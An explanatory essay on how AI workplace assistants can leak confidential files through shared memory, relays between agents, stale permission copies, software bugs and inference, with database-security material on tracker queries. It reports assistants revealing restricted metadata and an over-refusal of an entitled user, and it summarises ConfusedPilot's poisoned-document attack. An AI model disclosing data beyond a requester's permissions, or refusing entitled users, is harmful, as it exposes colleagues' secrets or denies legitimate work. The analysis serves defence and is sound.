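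Stored memory can expose a file's contents long after the agent read it. OpenAI keeps an agent's memory separate for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack. Anthropic says that what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace. These boundaries stop the directors' channel from leaking into the analysts' channel, but someone can join a channel after the agent has stored a memory there. Suppose the directors discuss the plan with an agent in March, and the agent stores a summary of the file. In April they add the analyst to the channel for another project. If the analyst asks what the agent remembers about the reorganisation, the agent can answer without opening the plan or checking who is allowed to read it. If the analyst can scroll back to the March discussion, the memory reveals little more, unless the agent stored details from the file that nobody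 posted.

The requester's identity can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in multi-agent systems, tests an employee assistant that can look up only a public directory, alongside a specialist agent that can read full records in personnel, finance or security. The requester sends an ordinary planning message that does not ask for private data. The assistant cannot complete the task alone, so it asks the specialist a question and relays the reply. Four fields of each record contain unique marker strings, which make leaks recognisable. The study varies whether the question includes the requester's identity, whether the specialist's prompt presents the assistant as a trusted peer or an untrusted client, and whether the record tool itself restricts fields.

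If the requester's identity is not passed along with the question, the specialist agent cannot apply that person's permissions, because it receives only a request from another company agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as particularly susceptible to this problem because they "are generally not trained to question the user's authority".

### How far the comparison holds

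Writers on language models often use "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy did. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it as an attack in which someone manipulates an agent through the content it reads. That definition would exclude the analyst, who asks an honest question. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also describes a program that somebody tricks. Hardy's account and the formal condition apply when the program uses an authority that the requester lacks, whether or not anyone tricked it.

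*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applied the term "confused deputy" to Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot. It considers a dishonest employee who shares a misleading document that distorts the answers colleagues receive, so most of its demonstrations concern false information. It also found that Copilot could quote a file for a time after its owner had deleted it, because the search index still held a copy. This exposes information, but it results from an outdated index rather than from a user borrowing Copilot's permissions.

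In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about instructions that outsiders hide in text for a model to read, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model, so he recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied to the analyst's question, this rule amounts to delegated access.

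The diagnosis and the main remedy therefore carry over well, but the comparison is weaker in other respects. Hardy's compiler misused its permission to write to a file, whereas the assistant discloses what it has permission to read. Tymshare could have restored its billing file from a backup, if it had one, but nobody can make the analyst forget the closure. The leak may also go unnoticed because the answer looks like any other successful reply, whereas an overwritten file causes visible problems.

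Another difference is that the Tymshare customer named the file, while the analyst doesn't know the plan exists, so the search chooses the documents. In a pure capability design, the analyst would hand over a capability for each relevant file, but the analyst can't do this for files they haven't discovered. The practical substitute is to hand over the right to search everything the analyst can open. That removes the service account's excess authority, but the assistant still has ambient authority over all of those files, whether or not they are relevant to the question.

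Hardy's compiler also had no way to express whose authority it meant to use. An assistant's prompt can state that the requester is an analyst and that only directors may read the plan, and the model may still reveal the closure. An operating system that receives a request on the customer's authority refuses it every time if the customer lacks permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* attributes part of the difference to the model's behaviour, which is probabilistic and depends on the wording of the prompt. Telling the model who is asking is therefore a weaker repair than Tymshare's hat-switching call, which let the operating system enforce the limits of the chosen authority.

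A model may also withhold the secret after the assistant has read the file. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of authorisation in enterprise agents, treats the reading as a violation. In its example, one agent confirms the requester's authority before opening a confidential payment record, while another fetches the record at the same time as the payment policy. When the requester is unauthorised, both agents reach the same final decision, but only the first has followed the organisation's rules. By this standard, an assistant fails if it reads the plan through its service account for an unauthorised requester, even if it then declines to discuss it.

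Capabilities control who can open the file but can't control what someone says after reading it. They can still keep requesters apart inside the assistant. Miller and colleagues note that capability systems treat each running copy of a program as a separate party, whereas systems with access control lists usually group programs under broad accounts. A company could start a fresh copy of the assistant for each requester, with only that person's permissions and no shared memory. The director's copy would then have no way to pass the plan to the analyst's copy. But if the director asks for a cheerful update to the whole department, and the assistant includes the June closure in the draft, the director may send it without noticing. No check on the file can catch this mistake, because the director was allowed to open the plan.

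## Checking permissions before the model reads the text

A model can't repeat the reorganisation plan if the text has never been in its prompt or training data. The most dependable way to keep the plan from the analyst is therefore to have ordinary software filter the passages by permission before the model reads any of them. Where the filter runs in the search also matters, because a badly placed filter can ruin the answer even if it protects the plan.

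### Filtering before or after the search

The simplest method is to search the whole index and then filter the results, which engineers call post-filtering. The assistant finds, say, the ten passages closest in meaning to the question, looks up who may read each one, and drops those the requester may not read. This is as secure as filtering earlier, provided the filter always runs, but it can leave very few passages to answer from.

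Suppose the analyst is allowed to open 5% of the passages in the index, and that access is unrelated to relevance. On average, the analyst can open 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of the top ten passages, and the chance that the filter drops all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. When that happens, the assistant reports that it found nothing, even though the index may contain many useful passages that the analyst could read but that ranked below the top ten. To get ten readable passages on average, the assistant would have to fetch 10 / 0.05 = 200 candidates.

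In a real company, access and relevance are related. Employees mostly ask about their own work and can usually open the files about it, so post-filtering works better for those questions than this arithmetic implies. It works worse for the analyst's question about the reorganisation, because the passages closest to that question are mostly in the directors' folder. The filter might remove all of the first fifty results, while a staff newsletter that the analyst could read ranks fifty-first.

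The alternative, pre-filtering, first works out which passages the requester may open and then searches only those, so all ten results are readable. Searching them quickly is difficult. A computer can compare the question with a few thousand passages one by one, but for a million it needs an index, and an index of everybody's passages works badly for a scattered 5% of them. A common type, called HNSW, links each passage to a few others with similar meanings, and the search follows these links towards the question. Excluding the other 95% of the passages makes many links unusable, and the search can stop before it reaches anything the analyst may read.

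A company could instead build a separate index for each role. Searches would then be fast and return only passages the user is allowed to read, but a passage open to ten roles would take up space in ten indexes, and the staff handbook would take up space in every role's index.

### Speed, storage and missed documents

Two recent studies measured these drawbacks. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) used a million rows of Wikipedia text and invented 1,000 users with 100 roles. They compared post-filtering on one shared index, separate indexes, and their own method, also called HoneyBee, which divides the documents among a moderate number of overlapping indexes. They set each method to reach 95% recall. Recall is the share of the ten best passages, among those the user may read, that the search finds. The storage figures below are multiples of what one shared index uses.

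| How the test assigned permissions | Share the average user could open | Storage, one index per role | Storage, one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee against post-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like an organisation chart, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6× as fast for 1.4× the storage |
| At random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3× as fast for 1.9× the storage |
| Two layers of roles, up to three per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | Over 2× as fast for about 3× the storage |
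| Two layers of roles, up to nine per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain, since even an index per role was hardly faster |

Post-filtering is slow when users can open very little, because the search has to go deep to find enough readable passages. Recall rises in proportion to search depth at first and then levels off. Zhong and colleagues model the early, proportional part as recall = search depth × share accessible / number of results wanted. With a depth of ten, a 5% share and ten results wanted, recall is 0.05, or half a passage out of ten, as calculated above.

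That model leaves out any connection between what people ask and what they may open. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) tested the connection directly. It defines an index's inflation factor for a role as the number of items in the index divided by the number that the role may read, rounded up. For the analyst with 5% access, the factor is 20, so a search of the shared index has to keep a candidate list 20 times as long, and the computation required grows roughly in proportion.

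Their own method, Veda, sorts items into blocks according to exactly which roles may read them. It copies some blocks to where they are most useful, up to a storage limit, and merges others. A search starts with groups the requester may read in full, and looks deeper into mixed groups only if they could still contain something closer to the question. On three collections of between 212,000 and two million items, Veda was on average about 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee. A separate index for each role would have needed 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage of a single index.

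For an assistant, the accuracy results matter more. Han and colleagues ran queries that, like the analyst's question, resembled data the role could not read. On a collection of image vectors, recall fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 for both HoneyBee and the shared index with post-filtering. Veda and the separate indexes stayed at 0.99 or above. One version of ACORN, a method that filters while it follows the links, found fewer than 40% of the right items whether or not the query resembled readable data.

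A recall of 0.9 means that one of the ten best passages the user is allowed to read is missing from the results. In most office searches nobody would notice, but Han and colleagues give the example of a hospital, where a missed record can change a treatment decision.

Post-filtering works well for people with broad access. When a requester's combined roles covered more than 80% of the data, Han and colleagues sent the query to a shared index and filtered the results. For groups of fewer than about 3,000 items, comparing the query with every item was faster than using an index. A large company could sensibly use all of these methods, sending a director's queries to the shared index and a new recruit's to a small one.

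Both studies used computer-generated permissions, and neither tested a complete assistant, so their figures are weak evidence of how often employees get poor answers. The studies do show that a company can have a search that is both safe and good. The better methods kept nearly all of the results a user was allowed to read and needed modest extra storage.

### Out-of-date copies of permissions

An index arranged by permission has to change whenever the permissions do. When an employee joins, HoneyBee updates a table that lists which indexes each person should search. If a role loses access to a document, HoneyBee has to delete the document from that role's index. Han and colleagues write that keeping up with withdrawn permissions still needs work.

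The problem is worse when one company's assistant searches files that another company's software stores. In a white paper on rival assistants connected to its office software, Microsoft distinguishes two types of connector. When a user asks a question, a federated connector requests files from Microsoft's service, which checks the user's permissions at that moment. A synced connector copies files into the assistant maker's index ahead of time, so its filter may rely on old permissions. ChatGPT's admin-managed Teams app copies messages this way.

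Suppose the connector copies everything at midnight. At nine in the morning a director notices that the "Planning" group contains all the analysts and removes it from the plan's list of readers. At eleven the analyst asks about the reorganisation. The filter finds "Planning" on its copy of the list and lets the passage through. If removals happen at random times of day, a connector that synchronises every 24 hours leaves the old permission in force for twelve hours on average. A manager added to the list at nine also has to wait until the next day for the assistant's help with the plan.

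On 18 May 2026, Microsoft tested Copilot against ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise by asking each to summarise the same SharePoint files under different conditions. When the user had no permission to open the file, none of the four gave access. Microsoft says that with synced connectors, ChatGPT's and Gemini's results reflect permissions as of the last sync. It calls the delay before a permission change reaches the connector a "stale permissions window". It did not measure the delay, but says it depends on how often the connector syncs and whether it copies everything or only changes.

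Checking permissions when the user asks a question did not prevent every leak either. In one test, Microsoft restricted a SharePoint site to certain groups and asked about a file there from an account outside them. ChatGPT and Gemini gave no access. Claude said it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. Metadata can include file names, folder paths, titles and short extracts, and a title such as "Analyst team: June closure" would be enough to reveal a secret like the closure.

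Microsoft was comparing its own product with its rivals' and recommends its own, so its choice of tests should be treated with some caution. In one test, administrators had set a data loss prevention rule to block Copilot from using a labelled file, and all three rivals summarised the file for a user who had permission to open it. This shows that a company cannot rely on a Copilot rule to restrain other assistants, but it isn't evidence that the rivals gave anyone a file they had no right to read. In another test, the rivals failed to decrypt a protected file for a user who was entitled to it, which is an over-refusal.

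The white paper also lists "immediate authorization updates" as an advantage of Copilot, but Microsoft's own controls are not always so quick. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) tested new data loss prevention rules, including one that stops Copilot from using external email, and found that they took a long time to take effect. These rules control processing rather than who may open a file, so the delay doesn't disprove Microsoft's claim about permissions. It does mean that administrators should not assume a new rule protects anything on the day they set it.

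Microsoft recommends that assistants check permissions again at query time, even for files they have already copied. An assistant could search its own copy quickly and then check permissions with the file service for only the ten passages it would use. That would have stopped the analyst at eleven o'clock. It would not have helped the new manager, because a check after the search can remove passages but can't restore those the old list had already excluded. It also sends more requests to the file service and delays the assistant's response.

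### Permissions for everyone in the conversation

None of these checks stops the assistant from putting the June closure into a director's update to the whole department, because the director is allowed to open the plan. Bhatt and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who proposed limits on who may use a fine-tuned model, would also have the assistant check the recipients' permissions. Their rule requires everyone involved in an interaction to have permission to read any content the assistant uses, whether it comes from a search or from training.

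In their example, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant may use only files that both of them can open. If Bob copied Charlie into the email, Charlie must have access too. For a shared document, the assistant has to check the access of everyone who can read it. If acc(u) is the set of files that user u can open, the assistant may use acc(Alice) ∩ acc(Bob) ∩ acc(Charlie), the files all three can open. For the director's update, this set includes the handbook and the holiday calendar but not the plan.

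Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception. If Alice reviews drafts before they go out, the assistant can ask for her explicit consent to use a document that Bob can't open. If the assistant sends messages without review, it must leave the document out. Asking first is a better safeguard than relying on Alice to check the draft, because she can answer "May I use the reorganisation plan in an email to the analysts?" much more easily than she can spot one dangerous sentence in four paragraphs.

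The rule has a drawback that Bhatt and colleagues say little about. A file's list of readers records who may open the whole file, but people often have good reason to pass on one fact from it. For example, customers can't open any of a company's files, so when an employee answers a customer's question about a delivery date, the assistant could use the delivery schedule only if the employee consented, even though employees routinely tell customers such dates. If the assistant asks for consent in every ordinary email, employees will probably start to agree without reading the question.

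Bhatt and colleagues accept this strictness because they want a deterministic check, which gives the same decision every time for the same person and file. They consider the main alternatives useful but not enough, because each works only some of the time.

One alternative is to filter the model's output. Data loss prevention tools search text for patterns such as card numbers or health details, or classify it by rules. They can't detect whether an answer to Bob came from a document he isn't allowed to read. "Your team closes in June" contains no card number, and it would be proper to show that sentence to a director. Companies can also clean the training data by deleting repeated passages, removing personal details or adding noise. Bhatt and colleagues object that these methods offer no formal guarantee and that much of what companies keep secret, such as strategy and internal policy, isn't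 personal data.

Differential privacy is a way of training that guarantees a formal limit on how much any single record can affect the resulting model. With a privacy parameter ε, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an observer can learn only a little about whether one email was in the training data. But the closure may appear in thirty emails, and the limit for all thirty together is e^30, more than ten trillion, which is no protection in practice. Training could use a much smaller ε to protect the whole group, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that the model would then be too poor to use.

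A simpler objection to relying on training methods here is that the directors and the analyst would be using the same model, so training that hides the plan from the analyst would also hide it from the directors.

The case for deterministic checks is strong when permissions are set correctly, but an imperfect filter can catch mistakes that those checks miss when permissions are wrong. If the whole company can open a payroll file, a permission check would allow an answer taken from it, while a filter that looks for salary figures might stop it. A company has good reason to keep both, so long as it doesn't treat the filter as a substitute for the check.

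### Choosing who may use a fine-tuned model

A search can select different documents for each question, but a fine-tuned model has already learned from all of its training documents, so Bhatt and colleagues would limit the model to people who may open all of those documents. To build a model for a particular group, the company has to leave out any document that even one member can't open.

A company with thousands of documents and hundreds of groups needs a way to find combinations of documents and groups that meet this condition. Bhatt and colleagues represent the permissions as a graph, with a line between each document and every group that may open it. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of groups in which every group has a line to every document. A model trained on those documents is safe to give to those groups, because all their members may read all the documents.

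Take four groups: A is the directors, B the department heads, C the analysts and D the sales staff. The company has four documents. All four groups may open the handbook. A, B and C may open the planning templates, A and B may open the budget, and only A may open the reorganisation plan. The company can build any one of these models:

| Groups that may use the model | Documents it may learn from | Groups × documents |
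|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Handbook | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| A, B, C | Handbook, templates | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| A, B | Handbook, templates, budget | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| A | Handbook, templates, budget, plan | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Each document added to the training data excludes another group of users. A model for everybody can be trained only on the handbook, which is hardly worth doing, and a model trained on the plan can be used only by the directors. No group or document can be added to any of the four combinations without breaking the rule, so each is a maximal biclique.

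If the administrator has already decided who should use the model, the software only has to keep the documents that all the chosen groups may open. Otherwise it has to trade off including more groups against including more documents. Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique with the most lines, a count equal to the number of groups multiplied by the number of documents. In the example, the second and third models tie at six. Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut.

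The shortcut takes each distinct list of readers in turn. For the budget's list, {A, B}, it collects every document that both groups may open: the handbook, the templates and the budget. It then checks whether any other group may open all three. None may, so the result is two groups and three documents. The shortcut discards results with too few groups or documents and, from the rest, keeps the one with the largest product of the number of groups and the number of documents.

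The shortcut finds the best biclique if that biclique's groups exactly match some document's list of readers, but it can miss it otherwise. Suppose a company has two documents, one open to groups A, B and C and the other to A, B and D. The best choice is to train on both documents for A and B, which gives a product of four (two groups times two documents). But neither document has the list {A, B}, so the shortcut never tries it and returns three groups and one document, a product of three. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to be uncommon in large companies, where a few lists usually govern many documents.

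A larger drawback is that the product counts every group and every document equally. Five directors count for as much as two thousand sales staff, and a lunch menu for as much as the engineering manual. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding weights for importance in future work. Microsoft already offers the initial version of their method in Copilot Tuning, but Bhatt and colleagues do not measure how much worse a model becomes when it has to leave out the restricted documents.

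Combining fine-tuning with search makes the rule stricter. In a conversation with several people, the assistant may use only a model they are all cleared for and retrieve only documents they can all open. If no such model exists, for example because one participant works outside the company, the assistant has to use a general model not trained on company data. Researchers have since tried to ease the trade-off between users and documents by training separate add-on parts, called adapters, for different access levels.

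Permission changes are also harder to handle in a trained model. If the directors withdraw the analysts' access to the templates, a search index can exclude only the templates from analysts' results. The templates can't be removed on request from a model trained on them and the handbook, so the company must either withdraw the analysts' access to the whole model or train another. Bhatt and colleagues say that security must hold as access lists change, but leave the method for future work.

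### What a correct check still allows

Every check described so far relies on the recorded permissions, so none of them stops an overshared plan from reaching the analyst. Fine-tuning makes this worse, because the company could train a model for everyone on a plan that is mistakenly open to all staff. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permission lists can be wrong and that companies need to find and correct the mistakes.

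A lookup also doesn't check why someone is asking, as in the case of Yasmin and the medical records. A company could require employees to state a purpose with each question, but a dishonest employee would state a false one.

Checking permissions on documents also doesn't control what a model deduces from them, such as the closure from the budget, the calendar and the lease. Bhatt and colleagues say their design "provably protects confidentiality". This is true in the sense that the participants could have read for themselves every passage the model uses, but they may still learn more than the company wanted them to know.

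### A rule that the software failed to apply

The guarantees also depend on the software working as its designers intended. In early 2026, Copilot Chat malfunctioned for several weeks and summarised some emails with a confidential label, even though customers had set data loss prevention rules to exclude them.

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" for Copilot picking up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not seem to have the problem.

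The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reconstructs the timing from Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft identified the fault and began sending out a fix within three hours of logging it on 3 February. A week later it dated the start of the problem to 21 January. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros takes this as the day customers first reported the fault, but The Stack was unsure whether it was that or the day an update broke the rule. On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the fix's rollout to the remaining customers. The Stack thinks the fault went largely unnoticed for two weeks partly because the first alert described it mildly, as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages".

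There is no public evidence that anyone saw another person's email because of the bug. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had leaked across boundaries within organisations, but received a statement only after its article appeared. Microsoft also gave the statement to the technology site ITPro for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Microsoft said that users had written the emails themselves, that the emails were in their own Drafts and Sent Items, and that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft was responsible for the fault, but its assurance is plausible because a search of your own sent mail mostly returns things you wrote.

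Microsoft's further claim that its "data protection policies remained intact" is harder to accept. The policies may have remained in the settings, but they had no effect on those two folders. Confidential mail reached Copilot even though the customers had asked to keep it out altogether.

The bug therefore exposed text to the assistant that should have been withheld, but it did not let one employee read another's mail. It could still have led to a disclosure if someone had forwarded a draft that drew on a confidential email. A similar bug in the handling of shared files would have been more serious, because when a file's permissions are too wide, only the label rule keeps its contents from the analyst.

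A deterministic check also fails consistently. A model that follows an instruction 95% of the time leaks occasionally, but a rule that skips a folder can miss every confidential message in it while the settings screen still shows the rule as active. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder should have been easy. The site ran such a test after the fix arrived, sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. An administrator can put a similar message in every folder and ask about it again after each update.

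## Aggregation and inference: what database security found

Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied how people can piece together a restricted fact from permitted ones, as the assistant did from the budget, the calendar and the lease. The problem arose for census offices, which wanted to publish statistics without exposing any one person's answers, and for the US military, which wanted a single database to serve people with different security clearances. In such a military database, every item has a classification, and users may read only items at or below their own clearance. In both settings, users could still work out restricted information even when the software applied every rule correctly.

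### Two separate problems

*NCSC Technical Report* (1996), a review by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, defines the inference problem as users deducing more highly classified information from data they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem arises when a collection of data is more sensitive than any item in it.

Suppose a company hides salaries but shows everyone's grade and publishes a pay scale with one rate per grade. Anyone who sees that a colleague is on grade 6 can look up the salary. This is inference, and it takes only one visible fact and a general rule. It works better for some jobs than others. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that a job title may determine the salary in lower-ranking jobs, while two vice-presidents can earn different amounts.

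A rule of this type is called a functional dependency. If X determines Y, any two rows of a table with the same X also have the same Y. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, studied what happens when data is classified without accounting for such rules. If rank determines salary, a user who knows one captain's salary knows every captain's salary. The rules may be common knowledge, so Farkas and Jajodia (2002), in their survey *The Inference Problem*, count them and other outside knowledge among the things people make deductions from.

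The usual example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, because staff have to give out their numbers, but the whole book is classified. Lunt (1989), in *Aggregation and Inference*, reserves the term for cases like this, in which somebody has explicitly decided to classify the collection more highly than its items. A company might likewise consider its whole staff directory more sensitive than any single entry, because the directory would be very useful to a competitor's recruiter.

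It is often unclear what such a rule protects. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the agency wants to hide its total staff, the size of each department, or the names of people with special skills. Each secret needs a different rule. If only the sizes of departments are secret, for example, a directory that leaves out departments might be harmless. Unless the agency decides what it wants to hide, the limit is arbitrary. At a 1991 workshop, Ashby described army rules that classified any set of more than five records as secret and left smaller sets unclassified (papers collected in Burns 1993, *Research Directions in Database Security IV*). Some participants thought the army was really protecting something people could infer from the records. The researcher Catherine Meadows considered rules based on quantity fundamentally unsound. Organisations adopt them anyway, because they can't do their daily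 work if every telephone number is secret.

In other cases, only the link between two items is sensitive, regardless of the number of items. A list of employees and a list of salaries may each be harmless, while a list that matches them is sensitive. Sushil Jajodia called this the data association problem in his paper for the workshop. Dorothy Denning had earlier classed it as a type of aggregation.

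Researchers have also disagreed about how the two main problems are related. Jajodia's 1991 definitions include aggregation under inference. The 1996 review, which he co-wrote, treats inference as a weakness that users can exploit and aggregation as a kind of rule that organisations write, often to reduce that weakness. The later view is more useful because the two need different protection. A company could protect its directory by limiting each person to fifty entries, but that would not protect the salary of the colleague on grade 6, which anyone can deduce from one entry.

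### Subtracting one total from another

Researchers worked out the mathematics of inference most fully for statistical databases, which give totals, counts and averages for groups but withhold individual records. If the groups are small, these statistics can reveal information about individuals. In 1963, the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois, according to a passage quoted in Adam and Wortmann's survey, *Security Control Method For Databases* (1989). The list divided the doctors into more than two dozen categories, and then by speciality and area, which made it possible to identify individual doctors.

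A minimum group size is an obvious remedy, but it can still let someone work out one person's pay. Suppose a personnel database gives pay totals only for groups of five or more. A department has twelve people, including its director, and their pay comes to 780,000. Someone asks for that total, then for the total for everyone except the director, which is 640,000. The database allows both queries because the groups have twelve and eleven members. The director earns the difference, 780,000 − 640,000 = 140,000.

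A higher minimum blocks this pair of questions but not the method, because the requester can add more people to both groups. In the extreme case, the requester asks for the pay of everyone in the company and then of everyone except the director. To stop this, a database also needs a maximum. If it holds n people and the minimum is k, it answers only for groups of k to n − k people. In a company of 200 with a minimum of five, the limits are 5 and 195, which still allow groups of eleven and twelve.

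Jan Schlörer, who studied the method in the 1970s, called the second group a tracker. The requester splits a description of the director into two parts, A ("works in the department") and B ("is the director"). If q stands for the total pay of a group, then

q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A and not B).

The database refuses the question on the left but answers both questions on the right. This method requires the requester to know something about the person already and to find a new tracker for each person.

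### A tracker that works on everyone

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), removed that restriction. They showed that one well-chosen group, which they called a general tracker, lets a requester calculate any statistic that the size limits forbid. If C is the forbidden group and T is the tracker, then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

Everybody in the database is either in T or not in T, so the first two terms together count everyone once and the members of C a second time. The last two terms subtract everyone once, which leaves the number of people in C.

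The method works if T has between 2k and n − 2k members. C has fewer than k members, or the database would have answered directly. Adding fewer than k people to a group of at most n − 2k gives a group smaller than n − k, so the database answers all four questions. (C can also be forbidden because it is too large, and a similar formula covers that case.)

Denning and colleagues demonstrate this on an invented university college with twelve people and a minimum group size of two. The requester wants the salary of Dodd, the only female computer science professor, and uses the seven men as the tracker, since their number is within the required range of four to eight.

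| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or female professors of computer science | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, or female professors of computer science | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

The counts give 8 + 5 − 7 − 5 = 1, which confirms that Dodd is the only person who fits the description. The salaries give 119,000 + 90,000 − 104,000 − 90,000 = 15,000, which is Dodd's salary. The same tracker works for everyone else in the college.

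A group of between 2k and n − 2k people can exist only if k is at most a quarter of n. In the company of 200, with a minimum of five, any group of 10 to 190 people can serve as a general tracker, such as everyone who joined before 2020. The minimum would have to be over fifty to rule out general trackers by size alone. Denning and colleagues then give a second method, the double tracker, which uses two groups, one inside the other, and works for minimums of up to a third of n. Above that, Schlörer's individual trackers usually still exist, and the database would answer too few questions to be of much use.

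Finding a tracker is easy. Denning and colleagues prove that one must exist if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. If the minimum k is five, 20 records with eleven different job titles are enough. Schlörer calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups work as trackers, so a requester can find one by guessing. Trackers are more likely when the people in the database vary more, which is also when the statistics are more interesting.

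Limiting the kinds of question people can ask does not help much, because they can work out the answers to complicated questions by adding and subtracting the answers to very simple ones. A stricter design sorts people into fixed blocks and gives statistics only for whole blocks. Subtraction can then isolate a block but never a person. The drawback is that nobody can get a total for a group that cuts across the blocks. Denning and colleagues conclude that a database cannot offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics for whatever group a user chooses.

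### Redesigning the classifications

The designers of a military database can try to prevent a deduction by changing what people may see. Meadows proposed that an item's classification should be at least as high as that of any data affecting it. Jajodia illustrates the difficulty with a visible number A, a secret number B, and a published rule that A + B must be less than 20. If both are non-negative whole numbers and A is 17, then B is at most 2. Hiding A would take it away from people who need it, and if the designers hide the rule instead, people who enter values of A may break it without knowing.

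Hiding the link between names and salaries is simpler. The designers put employees in one table, salaries in another, and the link between them in a third that only cleared users can read. Ashby and colleagues recommend this for data association in general, since it leaves the names and salaries visible.

The design can fail when somebody adds a column that isn't secret. In an example by Garvey, Lunt and Stickel in Burns's collection, a designer adds each employee's start date to the salary table. Colleagues usually know when somebody started, so if only one person joined on 3 May, they can tell whose salary is in that row. Putting start dates in the employee table instead solves the problem.

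Garvey and colleagues proposed finding mistakes like this with a program that tries to prove the secret from visible data and may assume missing facts. In the example, it would report that someone who knows an employee's name and start date could deduce the salary, provided few people share that date. A security officer then judges whether those assumptions are realistic. This uses the officer's time well, but the program can only try assumptions that someone thought to include.

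When several combinations of items are dangerous, the designers have to choose which items to hide. T. Y. Lin's method finds items that appear in many of the combinations. Suppose the dangerous combinations are A, B and C; A, C and F; D, F, Y and Z; and E, F, G and H. Hiding F and either A or C breaks up all four and leaves eight of the ten items visible. The owner of the data can decide whether people need A or C more.

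Reclassifying data causes more problems as the database grows. Staff lose access to data they need for their jobs, and some facts can't be hidden because they are already public. Raising the classification of one item may also create a new way to infer another. Su proved that keeping as much data as possible visible is another NP-complete problem when functional dependencies are involved.

Most of these methods also make a closed-world assumption, meaning they consider only deductions from facts in the database. In practice, people also know things from colleagues, newspapers and now language models. Ashby and colleagues accept that this outside knowledge makes a general solution impossible.

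Designers may therefore decide to tolerate a weak inference. Jajodia's example is a plane whose destination is secret, although the ground crew have to know how much fuel it needs. If many destinations need the same amount, the fuel reveals little. Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern suggested measuring such a leak by how much it reduces uncertainty:

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the secret y, measured in bits, and Hₓ(y) is the uncertainty that remains once somebody knows x. Sixteen equally likely destinations give four bits of uncertainty. If the fuel load narrows them to eight, three bits remain and the measure is 1/4. If it narrows them to two, one bit remains and the measure is 3/4. The measure is 1 when x reveals y completely.

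Denning and Morgenstern themselves saw two serious faults in the measure. The real probabilities are very hard to find out, and the measure ignores how much work the deduction needs. For example, someone could in principle usually recover the original text of an encrypted message by trying every key, so the message counts as an almost complete leak even when nobody could decrypt it in practice.

Designers can limit aggregation by dividing up the collection. Suppose a directory has 1,000 entries in ten blocks of 100, and the company considers more than 300 entries sensitive. The company can give each employee access to three blocks. But an employee who needs a number from a fourth block can't get it, and two employees with different blocks can put together 600 entries. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argue that organisations should instead be able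 to specify the secrets they want to protect and control how much of each the database discloses. This answers the objection that nobody knows what the limit on the telephone book is for.

### Adding noise

A statistical database can also give slightly wrong answers. Ashby and colleagues describe how the US Census Bureau prepares a separate file for the public. It takes a random sample, removes names and addresses, and drops records with extreme values. It may also merge records, round numbers or insert invented records. Removing names alone would not be enough, since Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics could identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database.

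These methods suit a file that the bureau prepares once much better than a working database, where a payroll clerk needs the correct salary. A company could add noise only to the statistics it gives other employees, but those statistics still reveal a lot if the noise is small. Suppose the database adds an independent random error to every total, with a standard deviation of 5,000. A general tracker combines four totals, so the error in its result has a standard deviation of 5,000 × √4 = 10,000. The requester learns that the director earns 140,000, give or take 10,000, which is probably close enough.

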